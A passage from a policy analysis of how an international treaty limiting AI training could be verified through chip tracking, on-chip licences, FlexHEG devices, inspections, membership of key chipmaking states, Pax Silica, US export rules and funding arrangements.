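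Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) describes it as one of three chip measures that could become part of the annual defence bill. In March 2026 SIA called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, an SIA member, had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Demonstrations on H100s, mentioned in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, also make the claim of infeasibility hard to believe.

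The bill would also accept less demanding methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that lists "periodic" on-site audits as one option and allows up to a year before the requirement takes effect. Rehman objects that the owner could prepare for a predictable audit. A treaty that borrowed this wording would spend less on inspectors but lose much of the benefit of inspections.

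### Licences that run out

Unlike a location check, which only reports on a chip, a licence can stop the chip from working. In one design, the chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs it and grants an allowance of computing. The chip verifies the signature and deducts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it receives another. Under a milder scheme called offline licensing, the chip instead drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

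The extra silicon would be cheap. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Each working die from the imaginary fab cost the designer $429, so the blocks would add about $2. Ansari suspects that blocks protected against physical attacks would need more than 40,000 transistors each, but even at three times the size they would add only about $6 per chip. Engineering time and delays to new products would probably cost more, but nobody seems to have published a figure.

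Licences could reduce the need for guards at a data centre, because a state that expelled the inspectors would soon have no working chips. The delay would depend on how much computing each licence allowed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so if each chip held an allowance for a month of computing, a state could complete about 25 banned runs before the chips stopped. Daily allowances would prevent nearly all of these runs, but a technical failure at the licensing authority could then halt AI services around the world within a day.

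Many governments would also object to another country being able to switch off their data centres. Ansari considers this the main obstacle and rates remote switch-offs as politically speculative. Several governments could share the power to issue licences, as Scher and colleagues suggest. But if all of them had to sign each licence, any one could shut the system down by refusing. A majority rule would reduce that risk, but a large state might be outvoted.

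A related idea, the fixed set, would let a chip exchange data quickly with a chosen group of chips and only slowly with any others. This would help with the breakout problem at consolidated sites, where a government might connect clusters that belong to different owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues want developers to pursue fixed sets and offline licensing now, alongside more ambitious hardware, but they warn that better methods of training over slow links make networking limits less useful.

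### Secure devices attached to chips

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would also check what a chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to all the data and instructions that pass between them.

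A verifier might ask whether a company had kept a training run below 10^24 FLOP. Each chip's guarantee processor would record what the chip had done, and the processors would exchange signed records and add up the total. They could then confirm that the run was below the limit without giving the exact number or revealing the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a sensor would trigger deletion of the secret key the chip needs to sign its claims. The device could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

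FlexHEGs could replace many visits by inspectors and would reveal fewer secrets than an inspector who reads a company's logs. Fabs would still need monitoring, because a state could make chips without the devices. Petrie and colleagues say that this monitoring would probably have to cover all relevant fabs, as well as the factories that make the enclosures and guarantee processors. New inspections at these sites would use up some of the savings at data centres.

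The device also cannot detect what people do with the results. A company might use a model to search software for security flaws, and the computation would look much the same whether the company meant to repair the flaws or exploit them. This matters little for a limit on training, which depends on the number of operations, but it would matter a great deal if the parties wanted to forbid particular uses.

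A FlexHEG seems to have no published price. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the parts into new chips, adding them to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. An early version could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor for all its chips, protected by locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. The early version could therefore help inspectors but probably not replace them.

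### Trusting a rival's chips

An American official might suspect that Huawei's chips would report false totals, and a Chinese official might suspect that Nvidia's chips contained a hidden switch or sent secrets to Washington. Neither could check by reading the other side's documentation, because the finished chip might differ from the published design.

Ansari thinks even a government would find it impractical to alter thousands of finished chips one by one. A flaw inserted during design, manufacture or packaging is a greater danger because every chip in the production run would contain it. Both sides could check for such flaws by comparing sample chips with an open design, but Baker and colleagues list the automatic matching of a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem. Petrie and colleagues accept that an early international system would have to use chips made without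 foreign observers, and would treat this as temporary.

For existing chips, a partial solution is to put the checks in a separate device that both sides have examined. The evidence could then be reliable even if the AI chip gave false reports, as long as the device monitored enough of the chip's activity. This is one reason Baker and colleagues do not want a treaty to depend on a single technology.

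### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six separate ways of checking how states use AI chips. The first would use security features inside the chips to keep records for confidential analysis. It could give the most detailed view of the chips' work, but it depends on the chipmaker, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

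Two layers use equipment outside the chips. In one, which is where Baker and colleagues place FlexHEGs, network taps would copy the data that chips exchange so that a trusted computer could compare it with the owner's declared work. In the other, sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use, which inspectors would use to estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted computer to see whether the declared work accounted for the total. Companies could fit some taps and sensors to existing chips, but engineers still have to develop much of the equipment and the software to analyse the data.

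The other three layers rely on people. Employees could report violations through whistleblower programmes, inspectors could interview staff, and each country could use its own intelligence agencies. States could start all three quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work, because a small, loyal group might keep a violation secret.

According to Baker and colleagues, a fully developed version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and the others would be backups. The backups help only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss one violation in ten. If the misses are independent, both layers miss the same violation one time in a hundred. If half of each layer's misses come from a single hidden flaw in a part that both use, and the rest are independent, both miss it slightly more than one time in twenty. A second layer from a different supplier would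 therefore add far more assurance than another feature on the same chip.

Independent layers could also save money, because inspectors could accept a weaker and cheaper version of each if several covered the same violation. But Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around all three technical layers for now, so negotiators can't count on that saving. The analysis also covers only large-scale computing, with thousands of chips running for months, so it offers little help with a limit of sixteen chips.

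### What is ready

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as prototypes or working systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are little more than concepts.

Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections can be deployed now. Software-based location checks and chip registries should be ready in the near term. Licences built into chips, FlexHEGs and meters that count a chip's operations still require R&D. A control that lets a training run start only when several governments approve is speculative.

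The most developed mechanisms mostly suit a government regulating its own companies, while a treaty between rivals would need several of the least developed. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it is available now and well suited to a treaty. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari says companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in secret. The taxonomy also leaves out economic costs, so it can't show which mechanism is the best value.

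On-chip mechanisms could arrive too late. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that they would take another four years to become widespread. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no FlexHEG or embedded off-switch that anyone had built and tested against physical attack. If companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the 2024 estimate. Ansari thinks that chipmaking might have spread to too many countries for such controls by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one.

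Simpler methods could arrive much sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks for export controls that governments could have in place in about a year. An agreement that began before the 2030s would have to rely mainly on such methods and on people.

### Moving, guarding or checking remotely

The table compares three ways to verify chips that owners already have. The costs cover five years for the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 H100s. Remote verification here means a secure device on each chip and one inspection a year, assumed to cost $10,000.

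| | Full relocation | Monitoring in place | Remote verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs it avoids | Guards at many small sites | Transport, new space and idle chips | Moves and most visits |
| What it could miss | Chips that owners never report | Activity between visits, if no inspector is always present | Unregistered chips and false reports from flawed hardware |
| Ready in 2026? | Yes, where space is available | Yes | Location checks nearly; checks on use no |
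| Cost per chip over five years, assumed for illustration | $15,300 | $3,000 with four visits a year; $38,500 with an inspector always present | $500 plus the device, which has no published price |

A device that cost less than about $14,800 per chip would be cheaper than moving this laboratory. To be cheaper than cameras and four visits a year, it would have to cost less than $2,500 per chip. At a site with 10,000 chips, an inspector on duty day and night costs only $375 per chip over five years, so a device would have to cost less than that to save money. Its main advantage at a large site would be letting a company prove compliance without showing foreign inspectors its work.

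The laboratory would gain more financially but would probably have to wait longer. Petrie and colleagues expect international use to start in the data centres of leading AI companies, where a violation would matter most. Inspectors could work alongside the first devices there and compare results. Until the devices had proved reliable, smaller owners could keep their chips on their own premises under cameras and occasional visits, if the other parties accepted the risk of missing a violation between visits.

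## Who has to join and who pays

Inspectors can enter a factory or data centre only if the government there admits them, so the controls depend on which governments join. Six members matter most because of what their companies make or own.

| Member | What it controls | What would go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs; five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity | The largest stock of chips would escape the limits |
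| China | Its own AI laboratories and the supply chain of Huawei, SMIC and CXMT | A rival could train large models on chips it makes itself |
| Taiwan | TSMC, with almost 90 per cent of leading-edge capacity | Nobody could count most new AI chips at the factory |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, with about 83 per cent of the HBM market | Inspectors would lose their best check on the logic fabs |
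| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Outsiders could equip new fabs |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography and about half of all silicon wafers | Outsiders could supply those fabs with materials |

The list is incomplete. For example, the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines. Some of these companies also have factories abroad, and TSMC's Arizona fab would need permission from the United States, not Taiwan, to admit inspectors.

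The United States and China have to act together. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### A council with two vetoes

At first the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, and either could veto a sale of chipmaking equipment or a lasting change to the thresholds. The veto would reassure each government that the other could not rewrite the agreement with the help of its allies. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

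A government could use its veto to protect itself from inspection. The chemical weapons ban avoids this for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them within 12 hours. Under the same rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both members agreed. Negotiators could therefore keep the vetoes over rules and equipment without letting a suspect block a visit to its own data centre.

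Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have no vote at the start, although much of the inspection would take place in their factories. Giving them votes on factory matters alone would slow decisions only a little and might win their consent.

### Taiwan without a dispute over its status

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and most governments, including the United States, do not recognise Taiwan as a state. If Taiwan signed the treaty on the same terms as other governments, China would probably refuse to sign.

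Taiwan's nuclear safeguards offer a model. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, but the agency kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under agreements that also involve the United States. These inspections do not require anyone to settle whether Taiwan is a state. The Taiwanese authorities could sign a similar technical agreement on chips with the inspectorate, with the United States as a third party. TSMC would then face the same counting rules as fabs elsewhere.

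The nuclear precedent also shows the limits of such an arrangement. Taiwan worked secretly on nuclear weapons while under safeguards, and the United States made it stop in 1988 after a Taiwanese scientist passed information to the CIA. Washington had a lot of influence because Taiwan depended on it for protection and nuclear supplies. Taiwan still needs that protection, but American companies now depend on TSMC.

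The nationality of inspectors would be a harder problem for chips than it was for reactors. Nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, whereas the MIRI draft also supports independent checks by the United States and China. Taiwan would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials, because China threatens to take the island by force. Inspectors from other countries could inspect the fabs instead, and China could compare their totals with the chips that arrive at packaging plants and data centres it is allowed to inspect. This would give China weaker evidence than its own visits to the fabs, but probably enough to reveal a large diversion.

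China's veto over equipment would also give it power over TSMC's future. The parties could reduce this risk by approving replacements for worn-out machines in advance, so that China could block expansion but not the upkeep of existing fabs.

### Can a partial coalition be enough?

One objection to any agreement is that a single country outside it could build the dangerous AI while the members held back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, replies that a coalition can prevent this if it controls the chips. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would wear out. They also could not secretly rent members' chips, because those would be in monitored facilities.

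The draft would also forbid members' citizens and companies from helping banned research abroad. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so a handful of them moving to a country outside the agreement could make a large difference. The team proposes funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for such a country to hire.

If a state still moved towards superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, then attack the project's computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. These measures could apply to states that never joined.

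The argument is persuasive about new chips but less so about old ones. If a fifth of a country's 10,000 H100s wore out each year, it would still have 2,000 after four years. Those could perform 10^24 FLOP, the size of training run the draft bans, in about six days. For several years, then, the coalition would have to rely on persuading or coercing the outsider. The team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, although sanctions did not stop North Korea.

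Better algorithms could also make up for a shortage of chips. The team accepts that this might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects a state with little computing power to need many years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a country with a hundredth of the coalition's computing power would need just over four years to match what the coalition can do today. At a twentyfold yearly improvement, it would need about eighteen months. A poorly equipped country would probably progress more slowly, because these rates come from a world with many well-equipped laboratories. But if existing AI could do much of the research, the delay might be shorter than the team expects.

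### China's own chips

The team says that outsiders could hardly produce advanced AI chips if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. The claim fails if China stays out, because China already makes some of these chips.

Huawei's output is small by world standards. The 132,000 H100-equivalents it shipped in the last quarter of 2025 were about 3 per cent of the total for the five large designers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

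Seven per cent of Colossus 2 is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under the same assumptions as before, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and one of 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling Aguirre proposes, in about four months. A coalition without China could therefore preserve a large lead in computing power, but it could not enforce either limit on China. If its members obeyed the limits while China did not, they would lose their lead in AI models.

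China would have something to gain by joining, because members could normally sell one another AI chips and its companies could buy hardware that American rules now restrict. Those companies would have to use the chips under inspection, and Chinese laboratories would have to accept the same training limits as American ones. The trade is uncomfortable for Washington, which would supply a rival with chips in return for the right to see how the rival used them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a cost of their plan.

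A production cap would make the bargaining harder. Suppose the cap were 3 million H100-equivalents a year, as in the earlier example. If quotas matched each country's share of shipments in one quarter of late 2025, China could make about 88,000 a year, fewer than Huawei shipped in that quarter. If China and the rest of the world each got half, China could make 1.5 million a year, more than all the AI chips its companies were estimated to own at the end of 2025. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the smaller quota, or Washington to offer the larger one. A limit on each country's total stock of chips, wherever they were made, might be easier to agree on.

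### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a group concerned with the supply of AI chips, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, factories, energy and transport that AI depends on. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026 (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026), and the EU signed the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan's presence shows that it can take part in an international chip initiative despite its disputed status, though China is not a member of this one.

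On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign. The next day, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), cited a *Financial Times* report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week.

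Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the US State Department's account of the text. The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules and proposes five working groups, including one on cooperation across the supply chain.

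These are commitments to cooperate, with no common list of controlled technologies or binding joint limits on exports, as 凤凰网 points out. Bean mentions criticism that Pax Silica as a whole is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its members could use the working groups to agree on definitions of AI chips or on shared records, but the declaration gives no member the right to inspect another's factories.

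The Silicon Highway, a proposed American system for verifying cargo, would help with the chain of custody. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), it would start in Panama, use cryptography to verify shipments, and compare customs declarations with shipping records, so that officials could concentrate on suspicious cargo. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for it, but by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had received an award. It had also found no record of how much of a separate $250 million fund for Pax Silica the government had committed.

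Chinese reactions suggest Pax Silica would be a poor starting point for a treaty with Beijing. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. China's foreign ministry also objected to closed groups. The signatories could still coordinate their side of a negotiation, but China would probably insist on a new body that it had helped design.

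### The American rule on remote use

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from using third countries to get round export controls in this way, according to BIS (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

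Morrison Foerster says the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS released the rule the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, so membership of Pax Silica evidently does not guarantee easier access to American chips.

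A treaty would need similar information about who uses a data centre remotely, since rented chips can train a model just as well as owned ones. But the American rule restricts China without giving it any assurance about American laboratories, and it gives neither country's inspectors access to the other's data centres. It also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, which could increase the production that an agreement would later have to monitor. If China joined the MIRI agreement, the United States would presumably have to lift much of this rule in exchange for inspections.

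### Dividing the bill

Monitoring non-members also costs money, and the burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many non-members and few members to share it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this to deter small countries in particular. It proposes that wealthier members help with small countries' costs and that the founders, including the United States and China, do much of the early work. This would make joining cheaper but would also reward countries for waiting to join. The founders could offset this incentive by giving early members better access to shared computing.

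The table compares four ways to pay.

| Method | Incentive to comply | Incentive to join | Incentive to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions by states | Companies have less reason to resist inspections | Strong for poor states if rich ones pay most | Small saving, but a large contributor can threaten to go |
| Levy on each new chip | Slight reward for hiding chips | Little cost to states that make few chips | Avoids the levy but loses access to members' chips |
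| Costs left with companies | Companies want fewer and shorter inspections | Companies lobby against joining | Stronger if rivals outside are cheaper |
| Compensation for fabricators | Strong if payment depends on accurate accounts | Strong for states that make chips, weaker for those that pay | Leaving forfeits later payments |

If the inspectorate cost $1 billion a year, almost six times the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification, and states paid according to the United Nations scale, the United States would owe about $220 million and China about $200 million. Both could easily afford this, but either could put pressure on the inspectorate by paying late. Requiring a year's contribution in advance would give the inspectorate time to find other money.

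A levy would spread the cost over everyone who buys AI chips. At the late-2025 rate of about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, it would have to be $56 each, or 0.3 per cent of a $20,000 price. Under a cap of 3 million, it would rise to $333, because inspectors would still have to check the old chips and their costs would fall much less than production. A levy would also give the inspectorate a financial interest in allowing more chips. It would add little to the temptation to cheat. A fab that hid 6,000 dies, as in the earlier example, would avoid about $2 million in levies at the higher rate, while the finished chips might sell for $120 million.

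The simplest option is to have companies pay for monitoring, which a large fab could afford. The chemical weapons ban similarly made governments pay for verifying the destruction of their own weapons. That seems fair for banned weapons, but less fair for a factory that does lawful work and whose inspection benefits everyone. The MIRI team also worries that companies in non-member countries, free of these costs, would undercut those in member countries, and that companies would therefore lobby their governments not to join. The team suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. That would protect members' companies at home but not in other markets.

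Under a strict cap, compensation would cost far more than inspection. Ten fabs like the one in the earlier estimate would lose about $4.5 billion a year. Paying companies to keep machines idle would leave those machines ready for a breakout, so governments should pay to have them converted or dismantled instead. Governments would also have to base payments on capacity that existed before negotiations began, or companies might build new lines to be paid for closing them. If the cap raised chip prices, the fabricators might need no compensation.

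The best arrangement is probably for states to fund the inspectors, companies to pay for their own records and escorts, and fabricators to receive temporary compensation for proven losses from a cap. If this compensation were paid only after inspectors approved each year's accounts, fabricators would have a reason to cooperate and chipmaking states would have a reason to stay in the agreement.

### Sovereignty, espionage and market leaders

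Governments may object to a council of two deciding what their companies can build. According to 凤凰网, some EU members fear that even the non-binding Pax Silica would limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, because Washington's proposed rules are so broad. The MIRI draft goes much further, since members could sabotage a project in a country that never accepted the rules. Supporters reply that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so no state can treat it as a domestic matter. This argument is convincing only if the danger is as great as they believe. The draft at least binds the United States and China to the training limits, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons.

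Governments could also use inspections as cover for industrial espionage. Under the draft, a challenge inspection could take place within 24 hours, and a government might claim to suspect a fab when it wanted to see a new process. South Korea would worry about its secrets reaching CXMT, as Taiwan does about SMIC. The parties could limit the number of requests each year, charge the requesting state for unfounded ones, and let the host conceal equipment unrelated to the suspicion. These protections would not help once a secret had leaked, so a fabricator has good reason to ask for them before it admits anyone.

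The agreement could also protect today's market leaders. Quotas based on past production would favour TSMC, and the veto on equipment could stop newcomers such as Japan's Rapidus, which is trying to make leading-edge chips. The research ban would make it harder for a new designer to challenge Nvidia with a better chip. Governments could auction some quotas, reserve others for new companies, and let newcomers make advanced chips for phones and other permitted uses. But every new fab would add to the inspectors' work and make it easier to hide production, so encouraging competition would mean losing some of the advantage of a narrow supply chain.
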